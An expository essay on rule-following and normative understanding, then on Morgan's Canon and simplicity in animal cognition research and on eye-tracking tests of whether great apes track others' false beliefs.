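Some people can state a rule but can't follow it. Ryle describes people who know the principles of cooking or driving well enough to teach them, but who cook or drive stupidly. A rule can also be stated before anyone has followed it, since the inventor of a board game may write the rules before anyone has played. Ryle's remark that "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed" is true of Aristotle's logic, which put into words what good reasoners were already doing, but not of a new game. Even so, the inventor needs a language to write the rules in and some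 idea of what a turn or a move is, and cannot have learned all of this from stated rules. So people can explain a rule that they can't follow, but only because they can already do many other things correctly without an explanation.

### Plus and quus

It would be simpler if acting correctly were just acting regularly. Brandom calls this view *regularism*. On this view, a child follows the rule for addition because her answers form the pattern of addition. In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke, also drawing on Wittgenstein, published what has become the standard objection, and Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, explains it and offers a reply. Suppose that every addition problem a person has met so far involved numbers below 57. Kripke defines another function, *quus*:

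$$x \text{ quus } y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

| Problem | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 and 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

All the person's answers so far fit both functions equally well, so their likelihood ratio is 1. Even answers for all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56 would give no evidence for plus over quus. Asking for 68 plus 57 would distinguish the two, but an answer of 125 would not rule out a function that departs from addition at a thousand or a million, because any finite list of answers fits infinitely many functions.

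For most purposes we can give such functions a tiny prior probability, because children don't learn quus from ordinary lessons. With animals, the alternatives are less far-fetched. Ginsborg imagines a parrot learning to say "green" from samples that all happen to be green, opaque and inedible. To find out which of these features matter to the parrot, the trainer has to show it objects that have only some of them, such as a green apple or a translucent green cup.

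Another of Kripke's objections would remain even if we knew how a person would answer every possible problem. Suppose someone forgets to carry and answers 115 to 68 plus 57. Her answers, including this one, still fit some pattern perfectly. To call 115 a mistake, we need a standard that her behaviour can fall short of, and a description of what she tends to do doesn't provide one. Ginsborg compares this with salt, which tends to dissolve in water. When a sample fails to dissolve, nobody thinks it has done something it ought not to have done.

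Brandom finds the standard in how members of a community accept or reject one another's performances. He calls such norms *implicit* in practice. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, argues that this account fails by Brandom's own criteria and does no better than the reductionist theories he criticises. One reason to think so is that a community has accepted and rejected only finitely many performances, and this record fits many standards, just as the child's answers do. Another is that a whole community can be wrong. Brandom can reply that he never meant to build norms out of facts that involve no norms, because accepting and rejecting can themselves be done correctly or incorrectly. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't give a researcher a way to recognise a norm in a group of chimpanzees.

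### Winch's test

In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), the British philosopher Peter Winch proposed a test for whether a single agent is applying a rule. The test is whether it makes sense to distinguish a right and a wrong way of doing what the agent does, so that the agent could make a mistake. The agent need not be able to state the rule. Winch thought that all meaningful behaviour passes this test, even that of a freethinking anarchist who rejects the kind of rules a monk lives by.

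Two of Winch's examples show what he meant to exclude. A man who marks a ballot paper and drops it in the box without understanding the significance of what he is doing has not voted, even if his paper helps to elect a government. Winch also thought that a dog that performs a trick has not learned a rule, because its trainer has only conditioned it to respond in a certain way, and that we can say it has mastered a trick only because of its relation to human beings. Callahan, in *Winch on Following a Rule*, objects that this is sheer assertion, and cites Michael Polanyi's remark that Pavlov's dogs did not snap at the bell as if it were food. They had learned to expect food. This is a fair point against treating the dog as a mechanism, but an animal can have its expectation disappointed without thinking that it has done anything wrong.

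The test is ambiguous because it doesn't specify who must be able to draw the distinction. An election official can say that the man marked his paper wrongly, and a trainer can say that the dog rolled over the wrong way. Fairhurst (2019), in *Rules and Social Behavior in Peter Winch*, points out that the test, as Winch words it, therefore counts the uncomprehending voter as following the rules of voting. To exclude him, the test would have to require that the distinction mean something to the man himself, since even a clock can be wrong without having any normative understanding.

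Other critics deny that all meaningful behaviour follows rules. Alasdair MacIntyre asked, "Is there a wrong way of going for a walk?" Colwyn Williamson asked which rules he was following when he smoked his pipe or looked for a lost sock. In *Following a Rule*, Williamson (1989) argues that Winch's whole method can yield only empty conclusions. According to Fairhurst, Williamson also accuses Winch of a simple fallacy. Wherever there are rules, there are right and wrong ways of doing things, but it doesn't follow that there are rules wherever there are right and wrong ways. Wittgenstein, for example, found grave errors in his own early philosophy that were not breaches of any rule. These objections seem decisive against Winch's general claim, but not against the narrower claim that a creature able to recognise its own mistakes has some grasp of correctness, whether or not there is a rule behind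 it.

Winch also disagreed with the English political philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who thought that habit or custom accounts for most human conduct and that neither rules nor reflectiveness is essential to it. Winch replied that a blind habit can't adapt to new circumstances. In Fairhurst's example, two people are told to keep adding one, and both write 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. When told to start from 50, the first carries on from there, but the second writes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 again. The second person had only a habit. Winch thought that adapting as the first person did requires at least the possibility of reflection, meaning that the agent could understand what it would be like to act differently.

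Callahan defends Oakeshott by arguing that he never thought of custom as thoughtless. If so, Oakeshott and Winch disagreed less than Winch believed. But Winch also infers reflection from adaptability, and flying birds constantly adjust to one another without this showing that any of them could consider doing otherwise. A simple rule, such as keeping a constant distance from one's neighbour, describes what they do. Callahan notes that birds likewise don't use the map on which someone plots their migration.

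In the preface to the second edition, Winch weakened his claim. He now required only that behaviour exemplify rules or be "in relevant respects, analogous" to behaviour that does. Callahan takes this as a retreat, because behaviour analogous to rule-following is just behaviour from which someone might extract a rule. By that standard the flock qualifies, and the contrast between people and dogs disappears. Winch may have meant something narrower, but he would then need to say which respects are relevant.

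As a repair, Fairhurst suggests that an agent follows a rule only if it acknowledges the same commitments that an observer attributes to it. This excludes the voter and helps settle which of several fitting rules an agent is following. But the easiest way to find out what someone acknowledges is to ask, so the repair is hard to apply to a subject that can't answer.

### The feeling that something fits

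Ginsborg looks for something between stating a rule and merely behaving regularly. She imagines a child who has learned to count by twos from listening to other people, without learning to add. The child gets to 40 and says "42". When an adult asks whether she should have said "43", the child is surprised and insists that 42 comes next, though she can't say what this step has in common with the earlier ones. She takes "42" to be appropriate after what she has already said, without working this out from a rule. Ginsborg calls this *primitive normativity*. Similarly, a child sorting objects may feel that the green spoon belongs in the box with the other green things before she has the concept of green.

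This gives Ginsborg an answer to Kripke. On her account, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum and, each time, to regard it as the appropriate answer given one's earlier answers. If someone forgets to carry and says 115, we can call that a mistake because she didn't give the answer she was disposed to regard as appropriate.

However, the account makes normative understanding hard to detect. Ginsborg says that the child answers "42" because of her natural tendency to continue in one way rather than another, not because of her sense of what is appropriate. A parrot has tendencies of the same kind, so it could give the same answers as the child in every new case, although only the child would take them to be appropriate. Ginsborg also admits that she can't definitively rule out a simpler account, in which the child merely enjoys the prospect of an adult's approval. She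 rejects it mainly because her own account solves Kripke's puzzle, but that will not persuade someone who wants evidence about a particular child.

Another objection concerns a child who feels just as sure that 43 comes after 40. Ginsborg denies that this child is on a par with the one who says "42", since it is obvious to us that 42 is appropriate. This will not satisfy a sceptic, though every justification has to stop somewhere. For the study of minds, it matters more that primitive normativity may not include the idea of a mistake. Ginsborg says that a child who takes "42" to be appropriate need not think that another child who says "43" has gone wrong, since she may hear "43" as a word said at random. So a creature could have primitive normativity without full normative understanding, which includes a grasp of incorrectness.

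### Norms in other animals

In *Naïve normativity*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews (2014) extends the idea to animals. She adds a social element, a sense of "how we do things around here", and traces it to a more basic sense of whom one belongs with. Her example is the greylag goslings that imprinted on the ethologist Konrad Lorenz in the hours after hatching. They followed him as if they belonged with him, and Andrews supposes that they were calm near him and upset when apart. She grants that they meet Ginsborg's conditions only if they had the right kind of conscious response. The example seems weak, because a gosling could be distressed at losing Lorenz without sensing that the separation was wrong.

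A reader of Andrews's essay described a similar case, a fourteen-month-old who pushed small toys into a snack container and got very upset when anyone took them out. The child may have felt that the toys were supposed to be in there, or he may just have wanted them there.

Protests by bystanders avoid part of this problem. In *Animal Normativity*, Danón (2019) cites reports that when an adult chimpanzee is aggressive towards an infant, uninvolved females often protest loudly and others sometimes intervene. Because these bystanders are not defending themselves, the primatologists who reported this take it as a sign of expectations about how one ought to behave. Danón thinks it would be enough for the chimpanzees to find this particular act inappropriate, without having a general rule against hurting infants in mind.

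For more demanding cases Danón introduces *robust ought-thoughts*, which are thoughts about how things should be. A creature could apply them to the past, the future and imagined situations, even if it never thought about norms themselves. Chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo may have had such thoughts. None of them got an evening meal until all had come inside. One night two adolescent females refused to come in, and the keepers put them in a separate room to protect them. The next morning the whole colony chased and bit them. This looks like punishment for breaking a rule, but Danón offers a simpler explanation, that the others had marked the two as targets while they were still misbehaving. The others had also gone hungry because of them, and anger at that could have lasted overnight.

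### What silence and a correct formula show

If correct practice comes before stated rules, a subject's silence is poor evidence that it doesn't understand. Ryle mentions a sharp pupil who argues well and has never heard of formal logic. An animal that can't speak will be silent whether it understands or not, so its silence isn't evidence either way. When an articulate adult can't explain what she is doing, that is slight evidence that she doesn't understand it. If a clerk sorts a hundred contracts correctly but can say nothing about any of them, we might suspect that she is sorting them without understanding them, perhaps by the colour of the paper.

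The regress arguments show that stated rules depend on practice, but they don't show that speechless creatures have normative understanding. Perhaps only speakers can take part in the kind of practice that stated rules depend on, much as Davidson thought that only speakers could have beliefs. Danón lists Brandom himself among the philosophers who hold that humans are the only normative animals.

Reciting a correct formula does not prove understanding either. Ryle describes a weak chess player who learns every maxim a strong player can teach him and can recite them on demand. He still plays badly, because he does not think of the right maxim at the right moment or does not see how to apply it. Ryle also imagines that he has memorised the distance from Oxford to Henley as part of a list, but can't work out how far Oxford is from Nettlebed, a village on the way, when told how far Nettlebed is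 from Henley. Ryle thinks we would say that he no longer knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. The chess player and the man with the list may never have really known the truths they recite, but we can discover this only by seeing what they do with them.

A description of a skill can even interfere with using it. Williamson retells a story about the saxophonist Sonny Rollins, who read a critic's account of his style and tried to play that way. It only confused him, and he stopped reading about himself.

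In people, a correct explanation is still fairly good evidence of being able to follow the rule, because most people who can explain long division learned it by doing sums. It is weaker evidence when a speaker might have picked up the words without the practice, as a parrot or a language model might. Löwenstein (2017) argues in *Know-how as Competence* that knowing how to do something takes both the ability to do it and an understanding of what doing it well involves, and that this understanding guides the performance. If that is right, skilled performance alone doesn't prove know-how either, and the evidence has to come from signs that understanding is guiding the performance.

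### Which behaviour would be evidence?

Ryle thought the difference shows in how a learner treats mistakes. A circus seal learns its tricks by drill, and so does a recruit learning to march. But a recruit learning to shoot or read maps comes to judge his own performance. He can notice a mistake, correct it, and take care not to repeat it.

Self-correction is therefore an obvious thing to look for, although conditioning can produce similar behaviour. A rat that presses one lever, gets nothing and tries the other may be responding to the lack of food without thinking that it pressed the wrong lever. The evidence is stronger if the correction comes before any consequence, and stronger still if it comes despite a reward. For example, a parrot might say "green" when it sees a blue spoon, get a nut because the trainer isn't paying attention, and then change its answer to "blue". The nut should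 have strengthened the response "green". Even then, long training might have made the spoon such a strong prompt for "blue" that the parrot said it anyway, a moment late.

*Correcting others* is harder to explain by the creature's own rewards, but such an explanation is still possible. Chimpanzees may simply find an infant's screams unpleasant and attack whoever seems to be causing them. Researchers could check whether bystanders also protest when an infant screams for another reason, such as a fall, and whether they protest at rough treatment that makes no noise.

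*Extension to new cases* rules out rote learning and helps to show which standard a creature is following, as the green apple does for the parrot. It is much weaker evidence that the creature regards anything as correct, because animals readily generalise from their training, and on Ginsborg's account the parrot may extend "green" just as the child does.

These kinds of behaviour are most convincing when they all follow a single standard, especially a new one. Suppose the players of a game agree to reverse one of its rules. Players who understand that moves can be correct or incorrect should soon use the new rule to correct their own mistakes and other people's. Those who had merely learned to dislike certain moves would keep objecting to those moves until the habit wore off. Danón suggests a similar test for animals. Some chimpanzees can use a scale model of a room to find an object hidden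 in the real one, which shows that they can treat the model as a guide to where things are. Danón asks whether they could also use it as a guide to where things should go, but knew of no evidence that they could. Rewards might teach a chimpanzee to make a room match a model, so the best evidence would be a chimpanzee that succeeded on its first attempt, or one that put the furniture back without being offered food after somebody moved it.

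## Should the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour be preferred?

Chimpanzees that attack an adult who is rough with an infant may be enforcing a norm, or they may only dislike the infant's screams. There is nearly always an explanation, like the second, that requires less sophisticated cognition, and researchers must decide what to believe when both explanations fit the behaviour. Many appeal to Morgan's Canon, which the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894.

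### What Morgan meant

Under Morgan's Canon, we may not explain an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if one "lower in the psychological scale" could also explain it. Morgan put instinct at the bottom of the scale, intelligence that works by association in the middle, and reason at the top. His dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Halina (2026) recounts in *Morgan's Canon* that the dog first lifted the latch by accident and later did it out of habit, though a visitor might have thought that it understood latches. In his second edition, Morgan added that the Canon does not exclude a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

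Psychologists soon took the Canon for a rule of parsimony, which favours the simplest explanation if other things are equal, and most still read it that way. Morgan had warned against this, writing that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He thought the explanation that comes to us most easily is often the one we would give for a person. *Revisiting Morgan's Canon* gives the example of a dog that avoids your eye after you catch it chewing your shoe. The easiest explanation is that the dog knows it did wrong, but someone following Morgan would first ask whether it has merely learned what tends to happen when its owner looks angry. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* quotes an early critic, Adams, who concluded that the rule is unrelated to parsimony and "may on occasion work to exactly opposite effect".

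The Canon may also stem partly from the idea that thought needs language. Halina reports the historian Gregory Radick's argument that Morgan was at first influenced by Max Müller, a philologist who held that there is no reason without language. When research on animal communication cast doubt on Müller's view, Morgan turned to evolution for support. He held that evolution could make species' minds differ dramatically, so nobody should assume that an animal's mind resembles ours.

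The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that this argument is too permissive. As Heyes (2011) explains in *Simple Minds*, if evolution can increase or reduce any faculty in any species, a species could have a higher faculty without the lower one as easily as the reverse. Sober has since become more sympathetic. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) find a better argument in Morgan, which assumes that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces some useful behaviour, that behaviour gives us no reason to think the higher faculty evolved. But the higher faculty may have evolved because it was useful for something else, and the animal may now use it for this behaviour too.

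The first assumption can also mislead. Let L stand for having the lower faculty and H for having the higher one. If H requires L, then H can't be more common than L. But researchers usually know that the animal has L, and want to know whether it has H as well. The philosopher Tobias Starzak, whose argument Voudouris reports in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, points out that this calls for a different comparison:

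$$P(L \text{ and } H)\quad\text{against}\quad P(L \text{ and not } H)$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the species in some group have a lower faculty and 60% have both that faculty and a higher one. A species picked at random is then twice as likely to have both faculties (60%) as to have only the lower one (30%), even though the lower faculty is more common.

### Simpler in what respect?

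If the Canon is a rule of parsimony after all, its users have to say what they are counting. An experiment that Heyes discusses shows why this matters. In 2011 Victoria Horner and colleagues let six female chimpanzees pick tokens of two colours from a bucket. For one colour, the experimenter gave a slice of banana to both the chooser and a partner in the next enclosure. For the other, only the chooser got one. The chimpanzees more often chose the token that fed both, but chose at random when there was no partner. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence against the view that chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of others.

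Heyes offers another explanation. The experimenters had wrapped the banana in paper, which rustled loudly. Each chimpanzee heard the rustling just before she ate, so she may have come to like the sound through Pavlovian conditioning. The token that fed both animals produced two bursts of rustling and the other token produced one, so she could have preferred the first without knowing or caring what her partner needed.

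The rustling explanation requires a *less sophisticated process*, since a chimpanzee can like a noise without any idea of what someone else needs. It also requires *fewer kinds of process*, because a chimpanzee that cares about others would still learn by association as well.

Counting *evolutionary changes* can give the opposite answer. Fitzpatrick notes in *Against Morgan's Canon* that Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal, a co-author of the token experiment, have both made this point. Suppose humans and gorillas care about others' needs and orangutans don't. Chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than gorillas are. If chimpanzees care too, a single change in a shared ancestor explains the trait in all three species, but if they don't, there must have been at least two changes, such as a gain and a later loss.

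The amount of learning an explanation requires also matters. If chimpanzees turned out to help one another in a dozen unrelated ways, concern for others could explain all of them, while the associative account would need a separate history of rewards for each. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff defended the idea that chimpanzees understand other minds partly by arguing that it assumes less learning. Sober has shown that an explanation involving beliefs about beliefs can have fewer adjustable quantities than one involving beliefs alone.

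Voudouris collects nine definitions of simplicity from the literature and finds that they conflict. The rustling explanation is therefore simpler by some definitions but possibly not by others. Anyone who prefers it because it is simpler would also have to show that the kind of simplicity they mean makes an explanation more likely to be true.

### A guard against anthropomorphism

A better case for the Canon is that it corrects a human bias. People readily see human thoughts in animals, as Hans's admirers did, and a rule that favours lower explanations counteracts this. Its defenders then need to show only that observers tend to over-attribute such thoughts, not that simple explanations are usually true. One defender, Karin-D'Arcy, argues that the rule makes researchers more thorough when they design experiments. The problem persists. Heyes complains of "association-blindness" in many recent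 studies, often of primates, which conclude that animals "understand" something without mentioning that they might have learned it by association. She chose the token experiment as her example because it was excellent in every other respect.

Fitzpatrick distinguishes four versions of the Canon and proposes replacing it with *evidentialism*. All five positions differ in what a researcher should do when a higher and a lower explanation both fit the evidence.

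| Rule | What to do when both explanations fit |
|---|---|
| Prohibitive Canon | Reject the higher explanation, and never accept one |
| Conservative Canon | Accept the lower explanation, at least for now |
| Restraining Canon | Don't accept the higher explanation until the lower one is out of the running |
| Cautionary Canon | Remember cases like Clever Hans |
| Evidentialism | Accept neither until the evidence favours one |

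Some behaviourists, who wanted to explain behaviour without mentioning minds, adopted the prohibitive version. Fitzpatrick answers that they assumed only humans have cognitive processes, when that is a question for research.

The conservative version of this preference treats a lack of evidence for a complex explanation as a reason to accept a simpler one. Fitzpatrick's example is Peter Carruthers, who argued that simpler processes could explain the results of every experiment on whether animals monitor their own thinking, and provisionally concluded that they don't. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism". If the worry is that people accept explanations on too little evidence, they should suspend judgement rather than accept a different explanation on the same evidence.

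The restraining version avoids that mistake, and probably describes what most users of the Canon actually do. Fitzpatrick objects that it still puts the burden of proof on one side. Under evidentialism, a researcher should endorse an explanation only if the evidence gives some reason to prefer it to the alternatives, higher or lower. That evidence need not be behavioural. So Heyes's explanation based on rustling paper needs support as much as the explanation that the chimpanzees were being kind, and Heyes agrees.

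The history of psychology supports Fitzpatrick's complaint that the Canon replaces one bias with another. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists assumed, with little direct evidence, that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour. Fitzpatrick also suspects that Karl von Frisch would never have discovered the dance language of honey-bees if he had followed the conservative version of the Canon. He took decades to establish that the bees communicate, and throughout that time there was a lower explanation, that they simply followed the scent of returning foragers. But a follower of the restraining version could have kept looking, so the example counts mainly against the conservative one.

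A correction for a known bias should also match the size of the bias. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos too heavy, we subtract two kilos rather than record the lowest weight anyone could defend. But nobody has measured how much researchers over-attribute cognition to animals, and the error probably varies with the species, since people may see more of themselves in a chimpanzee than in a fish.

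One weakness of evidentialism is that people who over-attribute abilities to animals already think they are following the evidence, so telling them to follow it may not help. But Pfungst used controls, rather than a preference for lower explanations, to show that Hans was not doing arithmetic, and similar controls can also show when someone has wrongly denied an animal an ability.

*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* (anthropectomy means denying animals human-like traits) treats Morgan's Canon as a biased principle, but argues that a field gains from competition between biased principles, so individual researchers may follow their hunches. This seems plausible for a field as a whole, since a believer and a sceptic will each look hard for the other's mistakes. But the argument doesn't support the Canon as a rule for everyone, because then there would be no competition.

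### Association and cognition

In most disputes over the Canon, association counts as the lower process and cognition as the higher. In *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, Buckner (2011) calls the resulting method Standard Practice. Under this method, a researcher may credit an animal with a concept or a mental map only after carefully ruling out an associative explanation. But researchers have become less and less sure what counts as an associative explanation.

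Some distinguish associative from cognitive explanations by how a model of the animal's mind works. An associative model has nodes joined by links, and a cognitive model applies rules to propositions. Others distinguish them by what the animal can do. In one test, an animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. It then has to choose between B and D, which it has never seen together. B and D were each the right choice in half of their training pairings, so an animal that picks B seems to have worked out the order. The two criteria conflict if a model made only of links can pass the test, and Buckner notes that several recent models seem to count as both associative and cognitive. He wants to reform the distinction by using each approach to correct the other.

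Buckner also explains why every experiment should check for association. Conditioning occurs in sea slugs, fruit flies, and even rat spinal cords cut off from the brain. He borrows Sober's definition of a higher mechanism as one that makes possible everything the lower one does and something more. If an animal doesn't do the extra thing when it has a good opportunity, that is evidence that it lacks the higher mechanism. This is an ordinary likelihood argument, and it doesn't favour the lower explanation until the animal has had that opportunity.

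Critics doubt that the evidence that association is widespread is as good as it looks. If researchers credit association with every behaviour it could explain, it will seem common. Fitzpatrick cites Randy Gallistel, who has long argued that richer kinds of information processing explain even the standard conditioning experiments better. Heyes can cite more specific evidence. In one experiment, rats learned that a visible sphere marked an escape platform hidden under water. They then learned very little about where the platform lay relative to other objects around the pool. This effect, called *blocking*, is characteristic of associative learning and also occurs in honey-bees and snails. But Heyes accepts that people can sometimes produce such effects by reasoning, so blocking is good evidence of association but not proof.

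Heyes thinks association should always be considered as an explanation, but never preferred by default. She also doesn't think that an associative explanation makes an animal mindless. Modern theories of association involve memory and attention, and people who are good at learning associations tend to do better on intelligence tests, even after accounting for working memory and processing speed. In her view, the remaining difference is that associations link fairly raw traces of experience, such as the sound of paper and the taste of banana, while reasoning applies rules to more abstract representations that can be true or false.

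In a 2022 paper, Halina argued that *unlimited associative learning*, an idea of the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, can explain animals' performance on the standard tests of causal reasoning. An animal capable of it can learn about new combinations of features, connect events separated by a gap in time, and build new associations on old ones. A crow that learns to pull food away from a hole in one tube, and then does the same with a different tube, may understand that things fall into holes, or it may have linked a combination of features with losing its food. Halina wanted researchers to develop more detailed hypotheses about how animals process information, and to study errors and limits as well as successes, rather than run ever more tests to exclude association.

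If association can do that much, an associative explanation is not necessarily a simple one. Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, suggests that researchers draw some hypotheses from human psychology and others from the theory of associative learning, and then mistake the two sources for two kinds of mind. That would explain why nobody has defined the distinction. The explanations based on rustling paper and on concern for others would still be different hypotheses, because they predict different behaviour.

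### What researchers think of the Canon

Philosophers have made most of these criticisms, and researchers who work with animals are more favourable to the Canon. Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021), in *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, surveyed 210 of the 1,001 people they invited, all of whom had recently published in one of six journals. Of the respondents, 38.6% agreed somewhat and 31.9% agreed strongly that the Canon is important to use when interpreting results. In written comments, 30 stressed parsimony and 16 qualified or criticised the Canon, including one who thought it "often leads to more bias rather than less". The question didn't distinguish between versions of the Canon, so someone who thinks of it as a reminder about Clever Hans could agree as strongly as someone who accepts the lower explanation by default. The people who responded may also have had stronger views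 than those who didn't.

The same survey suggests why researchers might want some guard against bias. Of those who answered, 56% thought other researchers make stronger claims than their data warrant, but only 7.7% said they did so themselves.

A later survey by Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues, *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (2025), asked 220 comparative psychologists about the Canon in more detail. Around half said that the Canon, the contrast between association and cognition, or both were useful for designing control experiments. Halina, who co-wrote the survey, adds that scientists do not seem to think the Canon is about that contrast, although much of the published debate assumes that it is. The figure of one half doesn't mean that support has fallen since 2021, because the earlier question was about interpreting results. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an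 editorial in the journal that published the survey, concludes that researchers now use the Canon more flexibly and less dogmatically than in the past. That may well be true, but a survey of current opinion can't show how researchers used it before.

### Choosing what to test

Voudouris defends the use that half the respondents recognised, which is designing controls. He argues that simplicity can help researchers think of hypotheses but gives them no reason to accept one.

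In 2020 Fayet, Hansen and Biro reported that two Atlantic puffins, one in Wales and one in Iceland, had apparently scratched themselves with sticks, and proposed that the birds were using tools. Other researchers soon suggested simpler explanations. A puffin might have been playing with the stick when it tried to scratch itself with its beak, or carrying the stick to its nest, or displaying it to claim a nest site. These explanations are useful because they make different predictions. A bird that uses sticks as tools should pick them up more often when it itches, and a nest-builder should carry them mainly in the breeding season. But simplicity couldn't settle the matter, because those who favoured tool use could argue that puffins already need most of the same skills to build nests.

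Simpler alternatives can be hard to think of. People had studied the memory of food-hiding jays for at least two decades before Brea and colleagues published a computer model that explained 28 experiments without any replay of past events. Voudouris suggests that looking for simpler explanations makes the search easier because simplicity has a limit, such as a fixed response that requires no learning, whereas explanations can always become more complex. He also recommends that researchers use different ideas of simplicity, and guides other than simplicity, so that they don't all consider the same explanations.

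When two hypotheses predict the same results, we can choose between them only by their prior odds, which sometimes favour the explanation that involves less sophisticated cognition. Fitzpatrick grants that thinking about one's own thinking is probably beyond a fruit fly's tiny brain. The odds are less one-sided for a chimpanzee, because humans, its close relatives, can do it. These odds depend on facts about the species, not on which hypothesis is simpler. Researchers can therefore use simplicity to choose which hypotheses to test, but not to decide which is true.

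If the chimpanzees in the token experiment chose tokens because they liked the sound of rustling paper, it shouldn't matter who was in the next enclosure, whereas a chimpanzee that cared about her partner might do more for relatives and friends. Horner and colleagues looked for such differences and found none. This favours the rustling explanation, although Heyes allows that their measure may have been too crude to detect a small difference. She proposes another test, in which the chooser hears rustling from the next enclosure but can see that her partner has received nothing. A chimpanzee that likes the noise should keep choosing the token that produces more of it, while one that wants her partner to eat should go back to choosing at random.

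## Can a test without words show that apes understand what others believe?

An experimenter can tell a chimpanzee's liking for rustling paper from its concern for a partner, because the two lead to different choices. Some psychologists argue that the usual experiments cannot distinguish *mindreading* from *behaviour-reading* in this way. A mindreader predicts what others will do from what they see, want or believe, while a behaviour-reader uses only observable cues, such as where their eyes point. David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", another name for mindreading, and researchers still disagree.

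### The logical problem

In 2000 and 2001, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. The two entered a room from opposite sides. In some trials, the subordinate could see a piece of food that the dominant could not. Subordinates went for that food and avoided food that the dominant could see or had watched someone hide. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees understand what others can see.

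Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk, later joined by Derek Penn, objected that nobody reads minds by telepathy. A subordinate can work out that the dominant sees the food only from something observable, such as a clear line from the dominant's eyes to the food. But then it could skip the thought about seeing and rely on the fact that dominants take food that is in their line of gaze. Elliott Sober draws the two explanations as causal chains, which Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, discusses. D is the dominant chimpanzee and S the subordinate. In the mindreading chain (M), S's beliefs about D's mind come between its beliefs about D's behaviour and its own action:

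$$\text{(M)}\quad \text{D's behaviour}\to\text{S's beliefs about D's behaviour}\to\text{S's beliefs about D's mind}\to\text{S's behaviour}$$

$$\text{(B)}\quad \text{D's behaviour}\to\text{S's beliefs about D's behaviour}\to\text{S's behaviour}$$

The objection is stronger than Morgan's Canon, which only favours the shorter chain. Povinelli and Vonk held that results of the usual kind "cannot add a single bit of evidence" specifically for mindreading. If every result is equally probable on both chains, the likelihood ratio is always 1. Philosophers call this the *logical problem*.

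False beliefs look like a promising way to test whether apes understand what others believe. An ape that expects a man to search where the food really is may be thinking only about the food. If it expects him to search in a place it knows is empty, it must be keeping track of something about the man.

### Predicting a mistaken search

In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues adapted a test designed for infants. They tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as the apes watched short films. To hold the apes' attention, the films showed a man in conflict with an unfamiliar apelike character called King Kong. In one film King Kong hid in one of two haystacks, and in the other he stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes. Two introductory scenes showed that either location could be the hiding place,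 and that a man who had seen which one was used would search there.

Each ape then saw one of two versions of the test scene. In the first version of the stone film, the man watched King Kong put the stone in one box and move it to the other. He then left, and King Kong took the stone away. In the second version, the man left before the stone was moved, so he saw neither the move nor the removal. In both versions, he returned and reached between the two boxes for 4.5 seconds without looking towards either, and the film ended before he touched one. The researchers recorded which box each ape looked at first.

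The two versions distinguish between several rules an ape might follow. In this table, the "expected" box is the one where the man should wrongly think the stone is.

| Where the ape looks | Man saw the stone move | Man missed the move |
|---|---|---|
| Where the stone was first | Other box | Expected box |
| Where the stone was last | Expected box | Other box |
| Where the man last saw the stone | Expected box | Expected box |
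| Where the man thinks the stone is | Expected box | Expected box |

Forty apes watched the haystack film. Thirty of them looked at a haystack as the man approached, and 20 of the 30 looked first at the expected one, which could fairly easily happen by chance (p = 0.098). Thirty apes watched the stone film, and 17 of the 22 that looked at a box looked first at the expected one (p = 0.016). Among the 29 apes that took part in both experiments, the preference was clearer (p = 0.001). Over the two films, 18 of 24 first looks went to the expected place when the man had seen the move, and 19 of 28 when he had missed it.

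An ape that always looked where the object had first been, or where it had last been, would have got one version wrong. The results also count against the idea that apes simply took the man to be ignorant, since an ignorant man might search in either place. But the last two rows of the table are identical. Krupenye and colleagues accept that an ape could pass any test of this type by following the rule that people search for things where they last saw them. They made the scenes unfamiliar and never showed the man searching while he held a false belief, so that the apes could not learn the rule from the films. But the rule is so general that an ape might already have learned it from years among keepers and other apes.

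Apes had also failed earlier tests in which they had to consider someone's false belief to choose food. The team therefore suggested that the apes' understanding may be implicit, meaning that it guides where they look but not every kind of decision. That may be right, but a narrow rule that guides only some behaviour would also fit this pattern.

### Could the man's return have jogged their memory?

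Cecilia Heyes proposed that general processes of attention and memory, without any rule about people, can produce looks that resemble mindreading. She calls this *submentalising*. For example, the man's return might remind the ape of where the stone was when he was last on screen. This explanation predicts that apes will look at the expected box in both versions.

Heyes had suggested that infants in such tests might miss what happens to the object while the actor isn't watching, and later look where they themselves imagine it to be. The eye-tracking data count against this explanation for apes, because the apes closely followed the object's movements.

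Heyes suggested testing the idea about cues by repeating the scene without living characters, and Krupenye, Kano and colleagues did this in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017). The apes made far fewer anticipatory looks and had no significant tendency to look at the correct place. If the return of any moving thing were enough to jog an ape's memory, the apes should have tended to look at the correct place in this version too.

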